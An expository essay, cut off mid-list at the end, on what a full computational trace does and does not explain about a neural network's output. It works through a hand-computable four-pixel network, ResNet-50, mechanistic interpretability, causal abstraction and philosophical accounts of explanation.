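# Why a neural network gave its answer: what tracing the computation explains and what it leaves unexplained

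## From pixels to a label: what a network computes and what a full record of it shows

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. The first list might contain the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the second a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Engineers choose the general structure of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers inside the program, often many millions of them, until the network answers most of a large set of examples correctly.

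Anyone who runs such a network can record every number it computes between the photograph and the label, and still have no idea why the label was "cat". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else an explanation needs. Some want a mechanism, meaning an account of the parts inside the network and how they act on one another. Others think that nobody can explain an output before knowing which alternative the questioner has in mind (why "cat" rather than "dog"?). Still others look to the training that produced the network, or want a reason of the sort a person could give for an answer. These views are easier to judge against an actual record. The record for a working image classifier is far too long to print, so a toy network comes first.

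### A network with four pixels

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that anyone can work through with a pencil. Four numbers go in and one comes out. It does no harm to picture the four inputs as the brightnesses of four pixels in a row, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and to read the output as a label: "alike" if it is 0, "not alike" if it is anything above 0. (The dividing line at 0 comes from Geiger and colleagues; the pixels and the two labels are only a convenience.)

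The network has two hidden layers, each a row of four numbers, between its input and its output. It computes each of these eight numbers, and the output, in the same way from the row before. It multiplies each of the four numbers in that row by a fixed number called a weight, adds the products, and replaces the total with 0 if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Without it, the three rounds of multiplying and adding would be equivalent to one, and the whole network could compute only a single weighted sum.

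An activation is the number the recipe yields for a particular input, and a forward pass is one complete run from input to output. Weights and activations are both numbers inside the network, but the weights stay the same from one image to the next, while the network computes new activations for each image.

This network has thirty-six weights, each 0, 1, −1 or −0.99, so most of the recipes are short sums. In the table, p1 to p4 are the pixels, a1 to a4 the first hidden layer, b1 to b4 the second, and y the output. The last two columns show forward passes on two different images. An arrow marks a negative total that ReLU turns into 0.

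| Activation | Recipe | Pixels (10, 60, 30, 90) | Pixels (40, 40, 30, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | p1 − p2 | −50 → 0 | 0 |
| a2 | p2 − p1 | 50 | 0 |
| a3 | p3 − p4 | −60 → 0 | −60 → 0 |
| a4 | p4 − p3 | 60 | 60 |
| b1 | a1 + a2 − a3 − a4 | −10 → 0 | −60 → 0 |
| b2 | a3 + a4 − a1 − a2 | 10 | 60 |
| b3 | a1 + a2 | 50 | 0 |
| b4 | a3 + a4 | 60 | 60 |
| y | b1 + b2 − 0.99 × b3 − 0.99 × b4 | −98.9 → 0 | 0.6 |
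| Label | | alike | not alike |

In the first image, the first two pixels differ by 50 and the last two by 60. The first hidden layer computes each difference as both a positive and a negative number, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, which leaves (0, 50, 0, 60). The second layer then holds (0, 10, 50, 60). For the output, the network adds 0 and 10 and subtracts 0.99 times the sum of 50 and 60, or 108.9. The result is −98.9, which ReLU changes to 0, so the label is "alike".

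The second image differs from the first only in its first two pixels, which are now both 40. The first hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 60) and the second becomes (0, 60, 0, 60). The output is 60 − 59.4, or 0.6. This is barely above zero, but any output above zero gives the label "not alike".

(One detail for anyone who goes back to the paper. Geiger and colleagues print the two 0.99 weights without their minus signs. This must be a slip, because with plus signs the first image would give 118.9 and the label "not alike", which contradicts what they go on to claim about the network.)

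The full trace of a forward pass is the record of every activation and operation in it. For this network, the trace contains the four pixels, nine activations and seventy-two operations: thirty-six multiplications, twenty-seven additions and nine checks for a negative total. A patient person can check all of it in a few minutes.

### A rule that appears nowhere in the trace

Suppose someone has read through the column for the first image carefully, and a friend asks her why the label is "alike". She can recite the column, and every line of her answer would be correct. The friend would probably still wonder what is supposed to be like what, because the pixels are 10, 60, 30 and 90 and no two of them match.

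The label is "alike" when both pairs of pixels match or neither does, and "not alike" when only one does. In the first image neither pair matches, so the label is "alike". In the second, 40 matches 40 but 30 does not match 90, so the label is "not alike". Geiger and colleagues write this rule as a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. One gate compares the first two pixels, another compares the last two, and the final gate compares the two results. They also argue that the circuit correctly predicts the effect of overwriting the hidden values mid-run, which is a much more demanding test than getting the labels right.

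Getting from the weights to the rule takes a little algebra. Of a1 and a2, at most one is above zero, and it holds the gap between the first two pixels, so the sum a1 + a2 is simply that gap. Call it d. In the same way a3 + a4 is the gap between the last two pixels; call it e. Then b1 + b2 is the difference between the two gaps, taken as a positive number, and the output before the final cut is

|d − e| − 0.99 × (d + e).

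If both pairs match, d and e are 0 and so is the output. If only the first pair matches, d is 0 and the formula gives e − 0.99e = 0.01e, which is small but positive. If neither pair matches, the part after the minus sign is nearly always larger than the part before it, so the total is negative and ReLU sets it to 0. The exceptions are images in which one gap is much larger than the other. The rule holds for all sixteen images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, the kind of input the logic circuit takes.

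The trace of a single image shows none of this, because it records one image and the rule describes what a whole class of images has in common. More traces help less than one might expect. The image (5, 5, 200, 200) also gets the label "alike", but all its activations are 0, so its trace has almost nothing in common with the column for (10, 60, 30, 90) except the final zero. Brightening the first pixel of (10, 60, 30, 90) from 10 to 40 changes the second hidden layer from (0, 10, 50, 60) to (0, 40, 20, 60) and the total before the last cut from −98.9 to −39.2, but the label stays the same. The numbers that change most in a trace can therefore be irrelevant to the label, and images that count as the same under the rule can have very different traces.

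The rule was in the weights all along, since half a page of algebra is enough to derive it. In a strict sense it adds no information, because it follows from thirty-six numbers the reader already had. But Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms in the same sense, and plenty of people know the axioms without knowing the theorems. Similarly, someone who has the weights but hasn't done the algebra can calculate the label for any image and still be unable to say what the "alike" images share, even though she isn't missing any data.

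### The same record for a real classifier

ResNet-50 is an image classifier, modest by current standards, whose design was introduced in *Deep Residual Learning* (He, 2016). It has fifty layers, where the toy has three rounds of arithmetic. It takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and produces 1,000 scores, one for each category (tench, goldfish, great white shark and so on) in a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. The documentation for *resnet50*, a trained copy in the widely used software library PyTorch, lists 25,557,032 weights and 4.09 billion operations per image, where an operation is one multiplication and the addition that follows it. *Deep Residual Learning* uses the same unit and gives 3.8 billion for the original layout, which differs slightly from the library's copy.

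ResNet-50 performs 4 billion multiplications per photograph with only 25 million weights because most of its layers are convolutions. In a convolution, the program slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image and uses the same grid at every position. On average, each weight is used about 160 times per photograph.

A person would need a little over a year to read the trace of ResNet-50 processing one photograph, at one number a second, eight hours a day, with no days off. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) gives the network a total of 11.1 million activations per image, counting only the outputs of the convolutions. Checking the arithmetic would take about 130 years without sleep, even at a superhuman rate of one multiplication and addition per second.

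*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls its strictest notion of transparency simulatability. By this standard, a person fully understands a model only if she can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The paper concedes that "reasonable" is vague, but adds that human limits narrow its range to only several orders of magnitude. The four-pixel network easily meets the standard. ResNet-50 fails because it needs roughly a hundred million times as many multiplications, more than a person could do in a lifetime. The paper also separates the size of a model from the work of one prediction. A decision tree, which is a program that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be huge while the path to any one answer stays short. By contrast, one prediction from ResNet-50 takes far more steps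 than the model has weights.

Length is only part of what makes ResNet-50 hard to understand. The toy network's trace fits in a small table, and a person can check all of it in a few minutes without suspecting that the label has anything to do with pairs. A reader who spent 130 years getting through ResNet-50's trace might well be in the same position. Length does make the problem much worse, because the half-page of algebra that yields the rule for four pixels has no obvious counterpart for 25 million weights, and it is an open question whether a comparably short rule exists for a network of that size.

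### Four questions inside "why did it output 'cat'?"

Explaining why a network gave the label "cat" is hard partly because people who ask may want quite different things. A full trace helps some of them much more than others.

People who ask why a network gave its answer may want to know how it computed the output, and a full trace shows them this. An engineer who suspects a faulty chip or a software bug needs the trace rather than a summary, because she is looking for the line at which a number is wrong. If "why" meant only this, a trace would be enough to explain every output of every network.

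More often people want to know why the network gave this label rather than another. It labels the image (10, 60, 30, 90) "alike" rather than "not alike" because neither pair of pixels matches, and "not alike" requires exactly one match. This kind of answer shows what would have changed the label. Brightening the first pixel from 10 to 60 makes it match its neighbour, which raises the output to 0.6 and changes the label to "not alike". Brightening it only to 40 leaves the label the same. The trace of the original run doesn't include either of these other runs. Anyone with the weights can compute them but has to know which ones to compute, and with 150,528 input values there are a great many changes to try.

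Why the network came to compute this way is a separate question. For example, the trace shows where the toy network's weight of −0.99 enters the arithmetic, but not why the weight isn't −1. It was designed that way because with −1, an image with exactly one matching pair would give e − e = 0, and the network would never output "not alike". The weight has to be slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, and −0.98 would work as well for the two images in the table.

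Nobody picked ResNet-50's weights, so explaining them requires describing the training. In the run that He describes, the weights start at values that a standard recipe supplies. The training program then goes through 1.28 million labelled photographs in batches of 256 and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. It does this for up to 600,000 batches, or about 120 passes through the collection. All of this is over before anyone records a forward pass. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, which come from different training recipes. The design and the number of weights are identical, but one set puts the right label first on 76.1% of ImageNet's test photographs and the other on 80.9%. If the two versions disagree about a photograph, the traces will show that their weights differ but not where the difference came from.

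Finally, someone may ask what makes the label correct. "Alike" is correct for the first image only if the task is to say whether two pairs agree. If the designers had wanted a detector for four identical pixels, the same output from the same arithmetic would be an error. Likewise, whether "cat" is the right label for a photograph depends on the animal that was in front of the camera and on what people mean by the word. Even with its better weights, ResNet-50 puts a wrong label first on about one ImageNet photograph in five, and the traces of those wrong answers are as complete, and their sums as correct, as the traces of right ones.

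An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The people who trained a network may know its full training history and still be unable to tell why it labeled one photograph "cat" and a nearly identical one "fox". A vet can be certain that the label is right without knowing how networks work. Some of the disagreement about what explains an output probably arises because people are asking different questions, but there is also plenty of disagreement about what a good answer to any one of them would look like.

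### What interpretability researchers lack

The field that studies these questions is interpretability, which tries to make a model's behaviour and inner workings understandable to people. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) quotes Gilpin and colleagues, who define interpretability as "the ability to explain or present in terms understandable to a human ...". By this definition, a description counts as an interpretation only if it is simple enough for its reader and uses vocabulary the reader knows. A complete list of activations can be perfectly accurate and still fail on both points.

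The same paper also uses the word simulatability, but to describe how easily a person can predict the model's output on new inputs from the outputs she has already seen. The four-pixel network shows how much this can differ from being able to step through the calculations. Someone with a calculator and the list of weights can work through every step without knowing the rule. Someone who knows only the rule can see at a glance that (12, 12, 7, 7) will come out "alike", even if she has never heard of a weight. The second person seems to have something the first lacks, although only the first could reproduce the numbers in the network.

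Geiger and colleagues open their paper by imagining that scientists could record an animal's neural activity at any level of detail while it performs a task, and could alter that activity with perfect precision. Many authors, including the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor and the neuroscientist David Marr, have argued that these scientists would still be far from explaining thought and behaviour. Scientists cannot do this with brains, but Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can more or less do it with artificial networks, where the only limit on what they can observe or alter is the computing power their tools require. Companies often keep the weights of their commercial models private, which leaves outsiders with no trace to examine. The company's own staff have the full trace, but it does not by itself explain why the model gave its answer.

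So calling neural networks "black boxes" is a little misleading, since nothing hides their contents. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take the metaphor to be about the difficulty of tracing the causal paths from particular inputs to particular outputs. They write that one could in principle describe a language model (a network that produces text) completely as one gigantic mathematical function, but that this description on its own would be "useless" as a genuine explanation of what the model does in a specific context. They call the mistake of thinking otherwise the Re-description Fallacy. Someone commits it by saying that a model merely multiplies matrices, or merely predicts the next word, and assuming that this settles what is going on inside.

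"Useless" may be a bit strong, because the complete description gives the output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can also change a number inside the network and run the description again to see what happens, and nearly all the experiments in the field depend on this. But the description doesn't show which changes are worth making, or which of the millions of numbers belong together as a part with its own function. In the toy, a1 and a2 belong together because their sum is the gap between two pixels, but the list of weights doesn't mark them as a pair. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by the causal parts inside it, spend much of their time looking for such groupings.

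## The view that a mechanism described at the right level explains the output

Many researchers think that tracing a computation can explain an output if someone redescribes the trace in terms of the right parts. They accept that the raw record is not enough. Millière and Buckner, for example, consider a complete mathematical description of a language model useless on its own. They also want an account, backed by experiments inside the network, of which components and activation patterns produce a particular ability, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers.

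Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, draw on psychology to reach a similar conclusion. Real events have many causal pathways, so a complete explanation would be "burdensome and counterproductive", and any usable one has to leave a lot out. People usually do this by naming only the causes closest to the event. Researchers who study a neural network can examine causes at any depth, so they can instead look for a simpler causal model that is still faithful to the network's own.

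Writing for the Stanford AI Lab, some of the researchers who developed this view add that walking through the arithmetic is a good explanation in a classroom. But people who ask about a deployed model mostly want to know other things, such as whether it treats all groups fairly, which a list of multiplications doesn't show.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use David Marr's three levels to identify what is missing. The computational level covers the goal and why the method suits it, the algorithmic level covers the steps and what the quantities in them stand for, and the implementation level covers the machinery that carries out the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's weights and matrix multiplications at the implementation level, about which researchers already know essentially everything. By this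 division, the table of sums for the four-pixel network describes its implementation, and the rule about matching pairs describes its algorithm.

### What a mechanism is

The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the standard account of mechanisms in 2000, mainly with biology in mind. They held that explaining a phenomenon means describing the entities and activities that produce it and how these are organised, from the conditions that start the process to those that end it. Entities are parts with properties such as a location and a structure, and activities are what those parts do to bring about change.

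Rabiza's (2024) paper on explainable AI (XAI), *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the account to image classifiers. The entities might be neurons, each holding one activation, or larger groups of neurons. The activities are operations like convolution and ReLU. The process starts when a trained network receives an image and ends when the network has a score for every label. To find the parts, a researcher breaks the task into smaller jobs, then looks for the parts of the network that do each one. If this succeeds, she can put the parts back together in a working model.

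A mechanism's parts are often mechanisms themselves, so this sort of explanation could in principle continue down to fundamental physics, but it has to stop somewhere. Rabiza notes that scientists stop at components considered unproblematic in their own field. For the four-pixel network, subtraction seems a sensible place to stop.

A second ingredient comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of interventions. As Millière and Buckner describe his view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. A good explanation must therefore answer the question "what if things had been different?" A true description can fail this test. For instance, saying that the network multiplied some matrices doesn't show when the label would have been different.

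The rule for the four-pixel network passes. For example, it predicts that brightening the first pixel of (10, 60, 30, 90) to 60 changes the label and that brightening it to 40 doesn't. The rule gives many such answers at once, while someone with only the weights has to calculate them one at a time.

Some philosophers would object that a neural network isn't a mechanism. On a strict reading, a mechanistic explanation must include every causally relevant structural detail, but a network is a piece of mathematics, usually run as matrix operations on general-purpose chips, with no physical object for each neuron. Rabiza answers that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit the hardware. This seems good enough for most purposes, because hardware affects how fast a network runs but rarely explains why it chose the label "cat" rather than "dog".

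### The car detector, and the trouble with single neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives what is probably the best-known early example of mechanistic interpretability. It examines individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the weights between them. One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars. Earlier neurons that respond to windows excite it from the top of its convolutional grid, and those that respond to wheels excite it from the bottom. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) adds a car-body detector to these parts.

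So the neuron is active because the photograph shows windows above wheels. This explanation is much shorter than a trace, and it can be tested. For example, the neuron should respond less if the photograph is turned upside down.

This leaves open what makes something a wheel detector. Olah compares the weights to the lines of a computer program and a label like "wheel detector" to a variable name, which is justified only by the code that defines it. In principle, one can trace the definitions back to the pixels, though he admits that this is a lot of work. His group tried it for a simpler family of neurons, which respond to curves. They worked out how the network builds these neurons from lines and smaller curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their description. Rabiza reports that the artificial curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is some of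 the strongest evidence in the field for the mechanistic view, because a mistaken account of the parts would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. They call this superposition. It saves neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, because later layers can still tell the two signals apart. It also helps that in a layer with n neurons, the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with n, although only n directions can be exactly at right angles.

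Tracing an output through single neurons is hard to interpret when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If it is active when the network answers "cat", the trace doesn't show whether it responded to a feature of a cat or of a car. Connections are even harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relationships.

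In 2023 Olah told an audience that the success of mechanistic interpretability would depend largely on how it dealt with superposition. Researchers have usually responded by analyzing features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons, instead of individual neurons. In one Anthropic study that Rabiza describes, researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A human judge, who didn't know which were features and which were neurons, found the features considerably easier to interpret. Researchers now use features of this kind as the parts of attribution graphs, which are diagrams of what led a language model to a particular output.

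It is still unclear what a feature is. Olah could define it as a human-understandable property of the input that the network represents, but he doesn't want the definition to depend on humans. He believes "in his heart" that features are the fundamental units of the network's computation, but he doesn't know how to make that precise. The view in this section depends on the network having right parts to find, so the lack of a definition is a weakness, though biologists also studied cells for a long time without a good definition.

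### Explanations that a network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we can expect a trained network to have understandable parts because neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

The argument starts from generalisation, meaning success on examples that were not in the training data. The world has regularities that can be described briefly. For example, one equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour. Training data reflects such regularities, and a network can do well on new examples only if it has learned some of them. A network that generalises must therefore contain structure that is shorter than a list of its answers, and this structure produces the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an idealised description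 of this structure the network's ur-explanation. They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle, whose answers people can trust only because of its track record.

Some neural networks are, in a sense, oracles that work in ways we don't know, since researchers have trained networks on random labels, which a network can memorise but which contain no pattern to generalise from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that an ordinary network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a set of faulty rules of thumb. Its ur-explanation would then be accurate but not very illuminating.

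The weakest step is probably the inference that if there is structure, people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but much harder to read. They call this inference the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, describe it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it.

They also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

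- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it. A chatbot also has a procedure for picking words from the network's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that are really in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people guess the output doesn't qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from input to output and leaves no unexplained gaps.
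- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

The third condition excludes correlations, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, because a correlation isn't a chain of causes. It also excludes statements of purpose, such as the true remark that one of the four-pixel network's weights is −0.99 so that the network can output "not alike". Even some celebrated results fall short. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. A gapless account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pair and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction. By the same standard, "windows above wheels" is only part of an explanation of the label "car".

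An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways it can be faithful to the network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

The four-pixel network shows why the distinction matters. Suppose someone proposes that it compares the first pixel with the third and the second with the fourth. On the sixteen images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, this rule gives the same labels as the real one, because both amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even. Nobody could tell from the outputs on these images which rule the network uses.

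The hidden layers do distinguish them. All eight hidden activations are 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The first and third pixels match in the first image and differ in the second, so the hidden layers don't encode whether those pixels match. The alternative rule gives the same output as the network on all sixteen images, but the network doesn't carry out the rule's intermediate steps.

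### Causal abstraction, one swap at a time

"Match" is a vague word here. The rule's intermediate steps are verdicts such as "same" and "different", while the network's are numbers, and somebody has to say how one kind of thing can match the other. The theory of causal abstraction does this, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for the whole of mechanistic interpretability. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, a simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if

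τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers.

L is the detailed, low-level model, here the four-pixel network. H is the simple, high-level one, here the rule with its two comparisons and final verdict. An intervention i sets some of the network's values by hand, and L_i is the network after this change. Run means carrying out the calculation and collecting all the resulting values. τ (tau) translates the network's values into the rule's, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the rule.

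The equation holds if two procedures give the same result. The first is to change the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the rule. The second is to translate the change into those terms, make it in the rule and run the rule. If the two results always agree, the rule correctly predicts both how the network ordinarily behaves and how it would behave if it were changed.

For the four-pixel network, τ leaves the pixels as they are. It sets the first comparison to "same" if a1 and a2 are equal and to "different" otherwise, and it sets the second comparison from a3 and a4 in the same way. It maps an output of 0 to "alike" and any higher output to "not alike". The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the rule, so τ does not use it.

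A common way to test such a claim is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on one image and overwrites some activations with the values they have on another. For example, the image (40, 40, 30, 90) gets the label "not alike", and its first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 60). Replacing the first two values with those from (10, 60, 30, 90), which are 0 and 50, changes the layer to (0, 50, 0, 60). This happens to be the other image's whole first hidden layer, so the rest of the run is the same as for that image, and the label changes to "alike".

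The rule predicts this flip. In the original run, the first pair matched and the second didn't. The swap changes the first comparison to "different", so neither pair counts as matching, and the rule gives "alike".

The network takes only the result of one comparison from the second image, not that image's label. Since (10, 60, 30, 90) is itself labelled "alike", its label could have come across with the borrowed numbers. But the swap still produces "alike" when the same two numbers come from (10, 60, 5, 5), even though both images are then labelled "not alike".

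The test can also fail, which makes it worth running. Suppose somebody claims that the first comparison is in b3, an activation in the second hidden layer. This is plausible because b3 equals the gap between the first two pixels, so it is 0 exactly when they match. The table compares the results of swapping b3 alone with those of the swaps of a1 and a2.

| Image run | Values overwritten | Total before the last ReLU | Label | Rule's prediction |
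|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 40, 30, 90) | a1, a2 set to 0, 50 | −98.9 | alike | alike |
| (10, 60, 30, 90) | a1, a2 set to 0, 0 | 0.6 | not alike | not alike |
| (40, 40, 30, 90) | b3 set to 50 | −48.9 | alike | alike |
| (10, 60, 30, 90) | b3 set to 0 | −49.4 | alike | not alike |

The last row refutes the claim about b3. The size of the first gap also affects b1 and b2, which keep their old values when she changes b3 alone. The third row shows that a single successful swap proves little. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network does what the simple model predicts. In this very small sample, it is 100% for a1 and a2 together and 50% for b3. The Stanford AI Lab researchers note that a network can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still score below 100% on swaps, because its solution doesn't follow the simple model.

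The failure of b3 also shows why people who hold this view insist on interventions. Probing, a popular method that takes less work, trains a small separate program to detect a property from the activations. A probe would detect "the first pair matches" from b3 with perfect accuracy. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

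### A network that learned the task

The four-pixel network is a fairly easy case for this view, because its designers chose the weights to make the structure visible. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a harder test on a network that learned the same task from examples. This network took four objects as input instead of four pixels, and each object was represented by a random list of numbers.

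Geiger and colleagues first looked for the two comparisons in individual neurons and sets of neurons, but no match scored above 0.73, where 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect and guessing would score about 0.5. They found a convincing match only after rotating the activations, which means describing the same hidden layer along new axes. They conclude that this trained network implements the rule, but in directions rather than neurons.

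A small made-up case shows what rotation does. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u and v, that mix the two gaps between pixels:

u = 0.6 × (first gap) + 0.8 × (second gap)
v = 0.6 × (second gap) − 0.8 × (first gap)

This example leaves out ReLU, which would cut off negative values. For (40, 40, 30, 90) the gaps are 0 and 60, so u is 48 and v is 36. For (10, 60, 5, 5) they are 50 and 0, so u is 30 and v is −40. Copying only u from the second image into the first gives 30 and 36. Those values correspond to gaps of −10.8 and 45.6, which no image could have, so it isn't surprising if the swap produces nonsense. But each gap can be recovered exactly by combining the two neurons, since the first gap is 0.6u − 0.8v and the second is 0.8u + 0.6v. Someone who knows this can change the first gap to 50 and keep the second at 60 by setting u to 78 and v to −4.

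A rotation is a mild redescription because it preserves distances and loses no information. Geiger and colleagues list many studies of language models that allow only linear redescriptions, which include rotations, and they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear one. Other researchers have found exceptions in small networks, including one that stores a repeated sequence of symbols in nested layers like an onion. But if researchers allow more elaborate redescriptions to handle such cases, they risk finding whatever algorithm they are looking for.

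### Which of several good explanations to prefer

An explanation that passes the swap tests may still have rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take criteria for choosing between them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They call these criteria explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

| Virtue | What it measures |
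|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the observations are if the explanation is true |
| Precision | How sharply the explanation narrows down what one should observe |
| Prior | How plausible the explanation is given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness and power | How well it accounts for data points one at a time (descriptiveness for actual data, power for possible data) |
| Co-explanation and unification | What it gains by accounting for data points together (again for actual and possible data) |
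| Consistency | Whether it is free of contradictions |
| Simplicity | How few entities it needs, how briefly one can state it, or how short a program could generate it |
| Fruitfulness | How well it handles data that nobody had when they devised it |
| Falsifiability | Whether it makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Whether every small edit makes it worse, counting both fit and complexity |
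| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a step-by-step causal chain, a criterion from their earlier list. Among explanations that meet both requirements, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness.

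They borrow the idea of being hard to vary from the physicist David Deutsch and express it as a formula. The score of an explanation E is log(Acc(E)) − k(E), where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. The formula is meant to detect explanations that stay accurate only because someone keeps adding exceptions.

The rule for the four-pixel network is a useful test because it has exceptions. With brightnesses from 0 to 255, the rule gives the wrong label whenever one pair differs by 1 and the other by 200 or more. On (0, 200, 0, 1), for example, neither pair matches, but the total is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the label is "not alike". This happens for about one in 1,300 possible images.

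Whether the explanation should include a clause about these images depends on the data. If the data consist of the sixteen images with pixels of 0 and 1, the clause adds complexity without correcting any labels, so the plain rule scores better. Over the full range of brightnesses, the clause would correct more than three million labels. The formula for the total would then be an alternative to the rule with its awkward exception, since it covers every image, but it doesn't describe matching.

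Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice. By their definition, a network that occasionally deviates from a simple algorithm strictly implements a more complicated one that includes the exceptions. They still see reasons to prefer the simple algorithm, which may lead to better predictions elsewhere and lets people describe the deviations as errors. Examining the network alone probably can't settle the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and they accept that the right scale depends on what the person asking wants to do. An engineer who has to guarantee the label for every image needs the formula, while most people who wonder why (10, 60, 30, 90) came out "alike" would prefer the rule.

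## The view that an explanation depends on what is asked and who asks it

Some philosophers think an explanation is an answer to a question. On this view, an engineer and a curious friend need different accounts of the four-pixel network because they are asking different questions. Nobody can tell whether even a complete description explains an output until they know what the person asking wants to know. The answer can still be a description of the mechanism.

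### How a correct derivation can fail to explain

Most later writers on explanation start from an account that the philosopher Carl Hempel published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. They held that explaining an event means deriving the fact that it occurred from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation needs. Someone who knew the premises in advance could have predicted the event.

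A full trace comes close to this ideal, because the pixels, the weights and the rules of arithmetic together entail the label. A strict follower of Hempel could add the physics of the chip, since arithmetic isn't a law of nature. If Hempel was right, the friend who hears the whole column of numbers for (10, 60, 30, 90) has no reason to call the explanation inadequate.

The best-known counterexample, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow. But we can derive the pole's height from the shadow in the same way, and nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

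Similarly, in the four-pixel example, if someone knows that an image has the label "not alike" and that its first two pixels match, they can deduce that its last two differ. But the label doesn't explain why they differ, because the pixels had those values before the network ran.

A derivation can also include true facts that make no difference. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills. Men who take these pills never become pregnant, so one can derive that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. The trace of ResNet-50 contains billions of operations, and the derivation doesn't show which of them made no difference to the answer.

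Hilary Putnam used the example of a square peg to argue that an account can get the causes right and still fail as a good explanation. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could use the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board to calculate every way the peg could move, and deduce that it never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought that this was either no explanation or a terrible one. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid and that the peg measures about 1.33 inches along the diagonal of a face, too wide for the round hole. This works for a peg of any rigid material, while the calculation about particles doesn't show that the material is irrelevant.

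Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that some people have good reasons to be interested in the particles. This seems right, because someone who asks why the peg is rigid needs to know about the bonds between its atoms, and the geometry won't help her. But Sober's point makes the better explanation depend on the question, as the view in this section claims.

### What a why-question contains

Bas van Fraassen developed this idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that a why-question has three parts, of which people usually say only the first aloud:

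- The topic is the statement that the person wants explained, such as "this photograph got the label 'cat'".
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, together with the topic itself.
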